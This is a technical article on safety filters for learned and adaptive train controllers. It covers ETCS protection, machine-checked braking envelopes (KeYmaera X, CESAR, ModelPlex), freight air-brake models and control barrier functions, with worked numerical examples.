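# Safety filters for learned and adaptive train controllers

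## Automatic driving, automatic protection and safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each command while the machine is running, lets through the commands that keep the machine safe, and changes or replaces the others. Engineers have built such filters for aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots, often under the name run-time assurance. Filters matter more as controllers become harder to check in advance. A learned controller, such as a neural network, acquires its behaviour from data or by trial and error. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates. Either may drive a machine better than a fixed program, but in general its next command is not guaranteed to be safe.

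Railways are a natural place to study safety filters because they separated driving from protection long before anyone proposed learned controllers for trains. Automatic train operation (ATO) controls traction and braking, keeps to the timetable and stops at platforms. Automatic train protection (ATP) is a separate system that supervises speed and distance and applies the brakes when the train is about to exceed a limit. The common European ATP is the European Train Control System (ETCS). The ERTMS Users Group states in *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) that "ATO is not a safety critical system". ATO may drive only where ETCS already guarantees safe movement, and any safety requirement that automatic driving raises is assigned to ETCS or another safety system.

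### Permission to move

Trains need so much distance to stop that drivers cannot rely on seeing an obstacle and braking in time, so signalling reserves track ahead of each train. Signalling is built on the interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting settings of signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) online vocabulary entry *interlocking* (Electropedia, 2017) defines it as a link between the controls that makes unsafe positions impossible. Once the interlocking has secured a route, the train can receive a movement authority. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) glossary entry *Movement authority* defines this as permission to run as far as a stated location.

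How far the authority reaches depends mostly on the train ahead. Under fixed-block signalling, the line is divided into set sections, and a train may enter a section only after the train in front has cleared all of it. Engels and Wille (2024), in *Comparing Lazy Constraint Selection Strategies in Train Routing with Moving Block Control*, describe two trains on one track, where the follower may have to slow down and stop at the end of its section because the leader still occupies the next one. Moving-block signalling has no set sections. The leader reports its position and confirms that it is intact, and the follower may run to within a small buffer of the leader's actual tail.

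Even then, the follower keeps an absolute braking distance, which is enough for it to stop safely even if the train ahead stopped instantly. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with steady braking at 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 200 metres, the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A moving leader normally needs distance to stop as well, so virtual coupling runs trains closer together under radio coordination. It spaces them by the difference between their braking distances, which engineers call the relative braking distance. If both trains run at 20 metres per second and brake equally well, the difference is zero and only a safety margin remains.

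In the survey *Railway Virtual Coupling*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) date the proposal for virtual coupling to the end of the 1990s and the first reported tests, on low-speed trams, to 2019. The survey's basic formula assumes that both trains brake equally well, so it gives too short a gap when the leader can brake harder than the follower. For example, a leader travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared stops in 160 metres. If the follower needs 200 metres to stop from the same speed, the gap must be 40 metres longer than the margin.

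### One control cycle

As a train drives itself towards a station, onboard equipment measures its position, speed and acceleration, and the ATO uses these to calculate how fast to go. ERA's *ERTMS/ATO* (2023), the European specification, divides the calculation into a speed profile that meets the timetable with as little energy as possible, a ceiling that keeps the train clear of the ETCS limits, and a profile for stopping accurately at the platform. The ATO then turns the result into a traction or brake command.

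ETCS makes its own calculation, which ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes. For each place where the train must stop or slow down, the on-board computer uses the slope of the track and the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee to construct a curve of speed against distance under emergency braking. Several times per second, it predicts how much distance the train would need if the emergency brake were applied immediately. The prediction is deliberately pessimistic, allowing for the train possibly continuing to accelerate until the brakes take effect and for a true speed higher than the measured one. When the train reaches the resulting limit, ETCS overrides the human or automatic driver and applies the emergency brake, an intervention that ERA calls the parachute.

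A correctly working ATO should never cause ETCS to apply the emergency brake. ETCS sends the ATO the data used to calculate the braking curve, and the ATO has to predict the limit and stay below it. The ATO cannot command the emergency brake itself. If ETCS brakes, its command takes precedence and disengages the ATO, according to ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, a chapter of the ETCS drivers' handbook. A human driver who approaches a stopping point too fast first gets warnings and, on some trains, a service-brake application. During automatic driving, ETCS suppresses both on such an approach, which leaves only the emergency brake.

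All this assumes that the brakes perform as predicted. ETCS must command the emergency brake in time, but it does not ensure that the train then slows as the braking curve requires. ERA's method reduces the nominal braking figure by one factor for variation in performance on dry rails and by another for reduced grip on wet rails. ERA concedes that braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model.

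The grade of automation (GoA) determines how much of the driver's work the ATO takes over. The table follows the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023).

| Grade | Who drives between stops | Who watches for obstacles and people on the track | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | ATO | ATO or an external system | Attendant |
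| GoA4 | ATO | ATO or an external system | Nobody competent to operate the train |

The protection system has the same duties at every grade of automation. The interlocking and ETCS keep trains apart, and ETCS enforces a safe speed. ETCS supervises speed and distance but cannot detect a fallen tree, so the driver has to watch the track at the lower grades and another system has to do it at the upper grades.

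Common European rules for ATO came into force in 2023, but they cover only GoA2. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes them as the basis on which railways can start deployment. The ERTMS Users Group includes requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 for information, as work in progress. *A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control* (Xie and Yang) states that railways worldwide already apply GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines. Any that do must be following rules other than the common European ones.

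### Why engineers want learned or adaptive driving

The European specification sets out what the driving function must achieve and leaves the algorithm to the supplier. A supplier could therefore use a learned controller, mainly to save energy. A train can reach the next platform on time in many ways, such as accelerating hard and then coasting, or holding a steady speed. Faster running generally uses more energy. Xie and Yang explain that long coasting saves energy but risks a late arrival. The best compromise depends on gradients, curves, tunnels, grip and the timetable. Xie and Yang list reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, among the methods for generating driving curves, but they consider the use of artificial intelligence in train driving to be at an early stage.

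Adaptive control is useful for trains because their mass changes with their load and their resistance to motion is never known exactly. Settings that suit an empty train may work badly for a full one, and an adaptive controller corrects them while the train is running. Wu and colleagues write the mass in their equations as a measured part plus an uncertain part, and add a term for forces that the model leaves out.

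Penalising unsafe acts during training can make them rarer but does not rule them out, because training maximises an average score. Suppose a controller earns 1 point for each punctual arrival and loses 1,000 for running past its stopping point. If it brakes late, arrives punctually every time and overruns once in 10,000 runs, it averages 0.9 points per run. If it brakes cautiously and is punctual eight times in ten, it averages 0.8, so training will favour late braking. A heavier penalty would lower the score for late braking, but it would not forbid any action, and it has no effect on dangers so rare that they never occurred in training. By comparison, the target for ETCS equipment is at most one failure to command the brakes in a billion hours.

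In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) acknowledge notable efforts to verify neural networks directly, but find that these systems are often too complex and changeable for a rigorous guarantee. They say that research on safe reinforcement learning generally either changes the training objective to reduce risk or adds a filter.

### The filter as a loop

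In Hobbs and colleagues' scheme, a filter takes the machine's state and the controller's proposed command as input and outputs the command sent to the machine. Each cycle of the loop works as follows.

1. Sensors measure the state, which for a train means at least its position and speed.
2. The controller proposes a command.
3. The filter determines the permitted set, meaning the commands that are safe in this state.
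4. If the proposed command belongs to the permitted set, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise it applies a permitted command instead.

A safety filter follows the controller's proposal as closely as safety allows. Because the safety argument concerns the permitted set rather than the controller, it holds for any controller, and engineers need not redo it each time they retrain a network. The argument does depend on a model of the train, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real train differs enough from that model.

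Step 3 is the hard one, because a state can break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. A train travelling at 10 metres per second, one metre before the end of its movement authority, is still inside that authority. But with braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, so it will overrun by 49 metres whatever anyone commands. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

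They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the filter can keep the system safe from then on. For the train, the edge of the safe set is a maximum speed for each remaining distance, and worse brakes lower that speed. The filter has to act at this edge, long before the end of the authority. If every command it applies keeps the train inside the safe set, the train will still be inside at every later check and will never leave. This property is called invariance, and guaranteeing that a safety filter works usually means proving it.

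Engineers can compute the edge of the safe set in advance, although this becomes intractable for complicated machines. They can instead simulate an emergency stop from the current state and check that it ends in time, which is close to what ETCS does. The simulation has to be accurate, and it becomes more sensitive to error the further ahead it runs.

### Switching, blocking and projecting

One type of filter responds to an unsafe proposal by switching to a fallback controller, a simple, trusted program that on a train might only apply full braking. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches for an imminent violation and a switch gives control to the fallback. Only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need full verification. The drawback is that the switch is abrupt. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may also alternate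 rapidly, which wears out equipment and annoys passengers. Designers can prevent this alternation by latching the switch, so that the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition is met.

When the controller chooses from a list of actions, the filter can instead block the unsafe ones before it chooses. Suppose a train has two power settings, a coasting setting and two brake settings. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter might leave the controller only the brake settings to choose from. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this action masking. A shield is a filter that permits or blocks actions according to a rule computed from a formal model. Shields suit signals and points because these have a limited number of positions.

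When commands are on a continuous scale, the filter can correct them more gently by projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. If the controller requests braking at 0.2 metres per second squared and safety requires at least 0.5, the filter applies 0.5. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters of this type produce smooth output but require more mathematics and more computing at every step.

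ATP is a switching filter. It passes the ATO's commands through unchanged up to the limit, then substitutes the emergency brake, and the driver has to re-engage automatic driving afterwards. The one difference from the loop above is that ATP does not inspect the proposed command. It works from the train's measured motion and allows for the seconds before the brakes take hold. ATP is also old, and IEC (2008), a reissue of a 1998 signalling vocabulary, already has a chapter each on automatic train protection and automatic driving.

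A learned ATO running under ETCS would thus already have a safety filter. Newer filters are worth adding only if they do something that ATP does poorly or not at all. ATP brakes harshly when it intervenes, and ERA warns that frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track. ATP also supervises only speed and distance, within a movement authority issued by other equipment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

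A mathematical proof covers every state in a model, including states nobody thought to test, but it applies to a real train only as far as the model matches the train. Controlled comparisons run the same controller with and without a filter, so researchers can attribute differences in collisions, energy use or learning speed to the filter. A simulation without such a comparison shows that a design can handle the simulated situations. Hardware tests include delays, sensor errors and worn parts, but only under conditions the testers could arrange. Service records cover years of ordinary traffic, including faults and bad weather. Because these records come from conventional protection systems, they are good evidence about switching to the brakes but weak evidence about learned controllers.

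## Machine-checked proofs that a train can stop in time

For a train that brakes steadily on level track, simple algebra gives both the edge of the safe set and the commands that keep the train inside it. This yields a control envelope, a proved rule for which commands any controller may choose in each state. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) derives such an envelope for a model of ETCS, with proofs checked by computer. Later proofs cover freight trains with slow air brakes, and a companion method turns a proved envelope into a check on an unverified controller.

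### Deriving the rule

The model describes a train at position p moving at speed v. Its movement authority ends at e, so e − p metres remain. The train can accelerate at rate A and brake at rate B, and its controller chooses a new command at least once every T seconds. The safety requirement is that the train never reaches e.

A train braking at rate B takes v/B seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2B. The safe set therefore contains the states in which

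e − p > v²/2B.

A train in the safe set may still be too close to e to accelerate. After the controller chooses to accelerate, up to T seconds may pass before it can choose again, and by then the train will be both nearer to e and moving faster. The envelope permits acceleration only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first term is the distance the train would cover in one period at its present speed. The second is the extra distance it covers by accelerating. The third is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed, v + AT. So the train may accelerate only if it will still be in the safe set at the controller's next decision.

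Full braking needs no such test. Replacing A with −B reduces the right-hand side to v²/2B, the stopping distance, so the test becomes the condition for being in the safe set. While the train brakes fully, each metre it travels shortens both the remaining distance and the stopping distance by one metre, so the margin between them stays the same. The filter therefore always has at least one safe command.

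A train at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s needs 200 metres to stop. To accelerate at the full rate, it needs about 215.1 metres (10 from the first term, 0.06 from the second and 205.03 from the third). Between 200 and 215.1 metres from e, the train is safe but must not accelerate at the full rate.

It could still do something gentler than full braking. Suppose the controller may request any acceleration a between −B and A. The same reasoning applies with a in place of A, as long as the train is still moving at the end of the period. With the numbers above and D for the remaining distance, the condition simplifies to

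a² + 81a < 8(D − 210).

Solving the inequality for a gives the limit at each distance. Because the inequality is strict, a real filter would have to stay slightly below the limit.

| Distance left (m) | Limit on the command (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 215.1 | 0.50 |
| 212 | 0.20 |
| 210 | 0 |
| 205 | −0.50 |
| 200 | −1.00 (full braking) |

A higher acceleration a always uses up more distance, so every command from full braking up to the limit is permitted. If a request exceeds the limit, the nearest permitted command is the limit itself. Projection in one dimension therefore means taking the smaller of the request and the limit, which is called clipping. At 205 metres, the filter would change a request to accelerate at 0.3 m/s² into braking at 0.50 m/s², and would pass a request to brake at 0.8 m/s² unchanged. Finding the nearest safe combination is harder when a machine has several commands to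 set at once, and control barrier functions are useful in those cases.

### Proving it for every run

The algebra is persuasive, but it covers one period at a time and is easy to get wrong once the model becomes more complicated. Platzer and Quesel used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Its basic form appears in *Case Study*, a web page about the train proofs:

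v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

Here z is the train's position, m the end of its authority and b its braking power. "Train" stands for a program that repeatedly chooses a command and then lets the train move according to its equations of motion. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if the train starts out able to stop in time, it will be within its authority after every run of the program, however long.

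The program lists commands, each with a condition for when it is permitted, and does not specify how the controller chooses among those currently permitted. A single proof therefore covers every controller that issues only permitted commands.

No one can check infinitely many runs, so the proof uses an invariant, in this case the safe set. It shows that the train starts in the safe set, that every train in the set is within its authority, and that one cycle of choosing and moving never takes a train out of the set. The last step is the hard one. For full braking, the proof compares rates of change. The remaining distance and the stopping distance v²/2B both shrink at v metres per second, so the train cannot leave the set. The argument avoids solving the equations of motion, which matters for trains whose equations have no convenient solution.

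These steps leave a collection of inequalities between real numbers. Algorithms can always decide whether such inequalities hold, but the computing time grows extremely fast with the size of the formula. The theorem prover KeYmaera, or its successor KeYmaera X, checks every step. *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes* (Mitsch, Gario and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers have also verified the logic itself in two independent provers, Isabelle and Coq.

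Platzer and Quesel's model covers more than the example above. An authority can end in a speed limit as well as a stop; for example, a train slowing from 20 m/s to 10 m/s at B = 1 m/s² needs 150 metres. The speed regulator can set any acceleration between full braking and A, and a separate protection unit applies full brakes once the remaining distance falls to a threshold. For a stop, the formula for this threshold is equivalent to the one that gave 215.1 metres in the example. The threshold is calculated for acceleration at A, so the protection unit would brake fully with 212 metres left, even though accelerating at 0.1 m/s² would be safe there.

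The model also includes the radio block controller, the trackside computer that issues movement authorities. It must not move a stopping point so close that the train can no longer stop in time. Because radio messages may be late or lost, Platzer and Quesel did not let the controller rely on knowing where the train is. When the old and new authorities both end in a stop, their condition lets the controller extend the authority but not shorten it. A separate message orders full braking in an emergency.

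Platzer and Quesel started from an outline of the cooperation protocol in the official ETCS specification and found that it prevented collisions only under further conditions that the specification did not state. They proved that the conditions on the safe set and the braking threshold are necessary as well as sufficient, so violating either one makes an overrun possible in the model. They also proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the radio block controller grants the authorities, which rules out a protocol that is safe only because it keeps every train stationary. They verified 13 properties in total, six of them fully automatically. The 13 include safety under a proportional-integral controller, the standard feedback regulator that trains use to hold a speed.

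### Finding the conditions automatically

Writing down a train's equations and its possible commands is routine. Finding the exact condition for each command is much harder, and most first attempts fail verification. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for these conditions. The engineer supplies the equations, commands and safety requirement, and leaves the conditions blank. For the ETCS model, which offers only full acceleration and full braking, the algorithm fills in the two inequalities derived above, and "true" as the condition for braking.

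CESAR treats the problem as a two-player game. One player chooses a command at the start of each period. The opponent decides how long each period lasts, up to T, and when to end the game. The first player wins if the train has stayed short of e, and otherwise the opponent wins. The safe set is every state from which the first player can win however the opponent plays. A command is permitted in a state if it keeps the train in the safe set until the next choice.

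The game can go on forever, so a computer cannot solve it by playing it out. CESAR starts by requiring the first player to pick one command and keep it. If that command is full braking, the endless series of periods becomes one uninterrupted stop, which is easy to solve and gives a stopping distance of v²/2B. This restriction can make the computed safe set too small, but it can never make the set include an unsafe state. For the train, the set loses no safe states, because if full braking cannot stop the train in time, no other sequence of commands can.

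Some machines need a sequence of commands. In one test problem, a robot has to travel along one arm of a corridor and then turn a corner into the other. From many safe states, holding a single command forever would eventually drive it into a wall. For such cases, CESAR lets the first player switch commands a limited number of times, and each extra switch can enlarge the safe set.

Kabra and colleagues want the envelope to be as permissive as possible. Of two correct solutions, they prefer the one with the larger safe set or, if the safe sets are equal, the one that permits more commands in each state. A standard beyond correctness is necessary because an envelope with an empty safe set is trivially correct but useless.

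This optimum depends on which commands the model includes. If it includes only full acceleration and full braking, the most permissive envelope still requires full braking at 212 metres. To get gentler corrections, an engineer has to add gentler commands to the model.

On a laptop, CESAR took 14 seconds to find the ETCS conditions, and KeYmaera X took another 9 to prove them. CESAR found provably safe envelopes for all eight test problems, and six of these were optimal, although the researchers tested optimality by hand. The formulas keep A, B and T as symbols, so one result covers every train that fits the model. Numerical methods for computing shields can handle some systems that are too difficult for this kind of algebra, but they divide continuous quantities into cells. Kabra and colleagues argue that this loses the rigorous guarantee and scales poorly as the number of variables grows.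 The algorithms for real arithmetic also limit how complicated CESAR's problems can be.

### Freight trains with slow brakes

A constant braking rate poorly describes how an American freight train slows down. When the locomotive lowers the pressure in the brake pipe, the change takes time to travel along the train, so the braking force builds up gradually. Mitsch and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, used a formula from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, to calculate how long this takes. The formula gives about 24 seconds for a 10-car train and 107 seconds for a 100-car train.

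Two controllers have been proved safe on level track. The first assumes that the air brakes do nothing until the full force is available, which is false but errs on the safe side. The second models the gradual build-up of force, and its proof needed about twice as many lines of human guidance. At 60 miles per hour (97 km/h), the first controller needs 1,072 feet (327 metres) more stopping distance than the second for a loaded 10-car train and 4,850 feet (1,478 metres) more for a loaded 100-car train. The FRA's target is that trains above 30 miles per hour should stop no more than 1,000 feet (305 metres) short, so the false assumption alone can use up the allowance. The FRA's safety target is a 99.9995% probability of not overrunning.

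KeYmaera X also produced a counterexample to a plausible way of calculating the stopping distance. When a train is already slowing down, that method uses the lower speed the train will have at the end of the control period. The final condition uses the current speed instead.

*Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) extended the proof to the full freight model of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which funded the work. The model adds track slope, drag from curves, and rolling and air resistance, which depends on speed. Some of the simulations' parameter values came from the FRA's *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (2013). PTC stands for positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection.

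Slope complicates the proof, which has to hold for every railway, including ones whose gradients nobody has entered yet. Kabra and colleagues first assumed the steepest permitted downhill slope everywhere, subtracting the pull of gravity from B and adding it to A in the simple formulas. This is safe but more cautious than necessary on gentler slopes. They then used the fact that slopes change gradually, so the slope a few seconds ahead cannot differ much from the slope under the train now.

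How much the slope can change depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which in turn depends on the slope. The researchers resolved this circularity by calculating a crude upper limit on speed from the worst slope, then using that limit to get a tighter one on the slope. When resistance is included, the exact solution of the equations involves trigonometric functions, for which no general decision procedure exists. The researchers replaced the exact solution with a polynomial approximation and proved that the controller uses the approximation only where it is safe.

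They then compared their controller with an earlier FRA algorithm in simulation. The FRA algorithm predicts the stopping distance by calculating the train's motion in small time steps. These steps introduce errors that can make the prediction too long or too short, depending on the terrain, so the algorithm adds a generous offset for safety. The simulated train had 75 loaded cars, started at 60 miles per hour and ran through a dip in the track. Kabra and colleagues tried 400 end points for the movement authority, and without the offset the FRA algorithm underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of them. The table shows one of these 19 cases, along with a second test on a hill crest.

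| Controller | Dip | Crest |
|---|---|---|
| FRA algorithm with offset | 2,021 ft (616 m) short | 1,539 ft (469 m) short |
| FRA algorithm without offset | 9 ft (3 m) past the end | 14 ft (4 m) past the end |
| Verified controller | 332 ft (101 m) short | 528 ft (161 m) short |

In the dip, the verified controller met the 1,000-foot target, while the FRA algorithm with its offset missed it by a factor of two. The researchers searched for these hard cases, so the gain on an average stop may be smaller. The crest result is weaker evidence than the dip result because the simulated locomotives were too weak to hold the train on the steepest slope. This violates an assumption of the proof, so the proof does not cover that run. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, a plain-language account of the project, describes the system as a proof of concept.

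### Checking an unverified controller while it runs

A proved envelope protects a real train only if something on board enforces it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the necessary checks from the proved model. The checks need only the train's measured state and the controller's command, so they can be run without knowing how the controller works.

ModelPlex tests whether the verified model could have gone from the previous state to the present one. Differential dynamic logic can express this using angle brackets that mean "after at least one run of". But the formula contains loops and differential equations, so evaluating it several times a second would be impractical. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover in advance to find a formula in ordinary arithmetic that implies the original one, and the on-board computer only has to insert numbers. For the example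 train at 20 m/s with two commands, the controller check is that the command is either full braking, or full acceleration with more than 215.1 metres remaining.

This check, the controller monitor, runs before a command reaches the motors or brakes. If the command fails, the filter discards it and applies the fallback, full braking. Mitsch and Platzer point out that waiting until the train has left the safe set would be too late, because the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback will work from there.

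Another check, the model monitor, tests whether the train moves as the proof's physics model predicts. Half a second of full braking from 20 m/s should leave the example train at 19.5 m/s. If the speedometer shows 19.6, the brakes are delivering only 0.8 m/s² and the proof no longer applies. A real monitor must tolerate small errors. A prediction monitor tests whether a command would remain safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

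*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that the fallback can recover from a violation if the offending action has had no permanent physical effect. A failed command that never reached the brakes meets this condition. A physical failure such as weak brakes is much harder to deal with, because it does not meet the condition and the fallback depends on the same brakes.

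The freight simulations include a demonstration of the monitor on an unverified controller, the FRA algorithm without its offset. As the train approached the end of its authority in the dip, the monitor raised an alarm at 5,368 feet, the point at which the verified controller started braking. Full braking at that moment would have prevented the 9-foot overrun. The same argument would cover a learned controller as well as a conventional algorithm like this one. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to check a neural car controller, but none of these train studies tested a learned controller.

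ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round, so the monitors cannot run directly without error, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of verified tools that converts a proved model into machine code, and tested the output on an ordinary commercial robot. Kabra and colleagues leave applying these tools to their freight controller for future work.

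### Wrong numbers, wrong readings and failed brakes

Everything above depends on the model being accurate. If wet rails reduce the example train's braking rate from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s² but the filter still uses 1 m/s², the filter permits acceleration until 215.1 metres remain and then brakes fully. The train needs 250 metres to stop, so it overruns by about 35 metres even though every command it received complied with the proved rule.

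Platzer and Quesel's study partly solves this problem by proving a version of the envelope for a train whose actual acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to a fixed amount u. The formulas are the same, with B − u in place of B and A + u in place of A. With u = 0.2 m/s², the example train has to start braking when about 269 metres remain, which is enough on the wet rails. However, it also brakes 54 metres earlier on dry rails, and someone still has to know that u is large enough. Proofs in which such parameters can change during operation need a different approach.

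Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the speedometer reads 19 m/s when the train is travelling at 20 m/s, the filter calculates a threshold of 194.8 metres for acceleration. At 196 metres it would let the train speed up, although the train already needs 200 metres to stop. A monitor using the same speedometer would not detect such a steady error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a runtime monitor is only as valid as the process that turns physical states into the values it reads.

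The movement authority is also an input. Platzer and Quesel proved that trains cannot collide if each stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap. The radio block controller and the interlocking are responsible for keeping the authorities separate, and the radio block controller needs the position of each train's rear to do this. If a detached wagon is standing inside a train's authority, the envelope will not prevent the train from hitting it.

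Full braking is always a permitted command only because the model assumes that B is greater than zero, and brake failure violates that assumption. As B falls towards zero, the stopping distance v²/2B grows without limit. On level track, a moving train with no working brakes is therefore outside the safe set, however much movement authority it has left.

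## Mathematical guarantees for filters that make the smallest correction

Clipping is enough for a train with one command and one range of permitted values. A machine with several commands also needs a rule for which commands to change and by how much. Even with one command, a designer may prefer gentle braking that starts early to hard braking at the last moment. Three families of filter deal with these choices: control barrier functions, reachability filters and predictive safety filters. They represent the safe set in different ways, so they differ in how much computing they need and how cautious they are.

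### The nearest permitted command

Suppose the controller requests commands r₁ and r₂, and the filter applies u₁ and u₂. If safety imposes one linear constraint, the projection problem is to minimise

(u₁ − r₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²

subject to

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ ≥ b

and to the limits of the motors and brakes. The numbers a₁, a₂ and b depend on the machine's current state.

Without the motor and brake limits, the solution is a short formula. If the request satisfies the constraint, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise the request falls short by s = b − a₁r₁ − a₂r₂, and the filter applies

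u₁ = r₁ + a₁s/(a₁² + a₂²) and u₂ = r₂ + a₂s/(a₁² + a₂²).

For example, a train may have an electric brake and a friction brake, which provide decelerations u₁ and u₂. Safety requires a total of at least 0.8 m/s², so a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and b is 0.8. The controller requests 0.3 from the electric brake and 0.1 from the friction brake, so the total is 0.4 too low. The filter adds 0.2 to each and applies 0.5 and 0.3. A designer who wants to spare the brake pads can count changes to the friction brake three times as heavily in the sum, and the filter then applies 0.6 and 0.2.

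The permitted command closest to the request is unique because the permitted set is convex, which means that every point on a straight line between two permitted commands is also permitted. If two different permitted commands were equally close to the request, the point halfway between them would also be permitted and would be closer than either. A set that is not convex can have more than one closest command. For example, a robot heading straight for a post can swerve equally far to the left or the right, and small measurement errors could flip the choice from one cycle to the next.

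When a command reaches its limit, the other commands have to make up the difference. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact solution to this case for a single safety constraint. If the electric brake cannot exceed 0.4, the method fixes it there and assigns the remaining 0.4 to the friction brake. If the request respects the limits, the method needs at most n rounds for n commands, because a command that has reached its limit never has to leave it.

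General-purpose solvers improve an approximate answer until the error looks small enough, so their running time is hard to predict. When such a solver fails, it may also be unclear whether the brakes were too weak or the arithmetic went wrong. Autenrieb and colleagues distinguish these cases by adding up the most that each command can contribute. If the two brakes can supply at most 0.4 and 0.3 but more than 0.7 is needed, no permitted command exists. Because rounding can hide a small violation, they also check each answer separately and class it as feasible, infeasible or unresolved.

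### Control barrier functions

The constraint uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a system stays in a set if and only if h is not falling whenever the system is at the edge. That condition is awkward for a filter because it restricts nothing until the system reaches the edge. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, which is safe but would never let a train get closer to its speed limit.

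The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The decay rate α is a positive number that the designer chooses. More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero can replace αh.

The proof of invariance is short for constant α. The quantity h·e^(αt) changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. So h·e^(αt) never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore

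h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

A system that starts with h at or above zero keeps it there forever. The theorem by Ames and colleagues also covers the general form. It applies when the command does not change too abruptly as the state changes and h has a non-zero slope at the edge of the set.

The function h is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition. In most mechanical models, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so it also enters dh/dt linearly. The condition is then a linear constraint on the command, which the projection formula can handle.

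The same paper also shows that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the set, the system returns, because h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise. The paper also proves a converse result. If any controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some choice of the function αh. In principle, the method therefore works for any such set, but someone still has to find one.

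A speed limit is the simplest example. Let h = v_lim − v, the margin below the limit. Accelerating at u reduces the margin at rate u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ α(v_lim − v).

With α = 0.4 per second, a train 0.5 m/s below the limit may accelerate at no more than 0.2 m/s². At the limit it must not accelerate, and 0.5 m/s above the limit it must brake at 0.2 m/s² or more. If the train can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing until the train is within 1.25 m/s of the limit.

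### How early the filter brakes

For stopping, the natural choice of h is the distance left over after a full-braking stop:

h = e − p − v²/2B.

Here, as before, e is the end of the movement authority, p the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. The remaining distance shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance grows at rate vu/B. Together they give dh/dt = −v(1 + u/B). Putting this into the barrier condition and dividing by v, for a moving train, gives

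u ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

The limit is −B, which is full braking, when h is zero, and it is higher when h is positive, so full braking always satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, apart from a factor of two, as one of their standard examples.

The choice of α changes how the filter behaves inside the safe set, but not the set itself. The acceleration limit falls to zero when h = v/α, at which point the train must coast or brake. The table shows the limit for a train at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s² and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Times are in seconds, so α is in s⁻¹.

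| Distance left (m) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | no restriction | no restriction |
| 300 | −0.50 | no restriction | no restriction |
| 240 | −0.80 | 0 | no restriction |
| 220 | −0.90 | −0.50 | no restriction |
| 210 | −0.95 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 200 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Suppose the controller keeps requesting more speed. With α = 0.1, the filter starts to brake 400 metres from the end and builds up smoothly to about three-quarters of full braking. The train finishes very slowly because the permitted speed near the end is roughly α times the remaining distance. It takes about 23 seconds to go from 5 metres to half a metre from the end. With α = 2, the filter does not brake until about 210 metres from the end, and then brakes almost fully. As α increases further, the filter behaves more like one that simply switches to full braking. A low α is reasonable for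 passenger comfort and a higher one for a busy line, although a high α causes trouble when the filter updates its command only at intervals.

### Constraints that the command affects only indirectly

If a designer writes the safety requirement as h = e − p, the remaining distance, its rate of change is −v. This rate does not contain the command u, so the barrier condition does not limit it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even unlimited braking power would not help.

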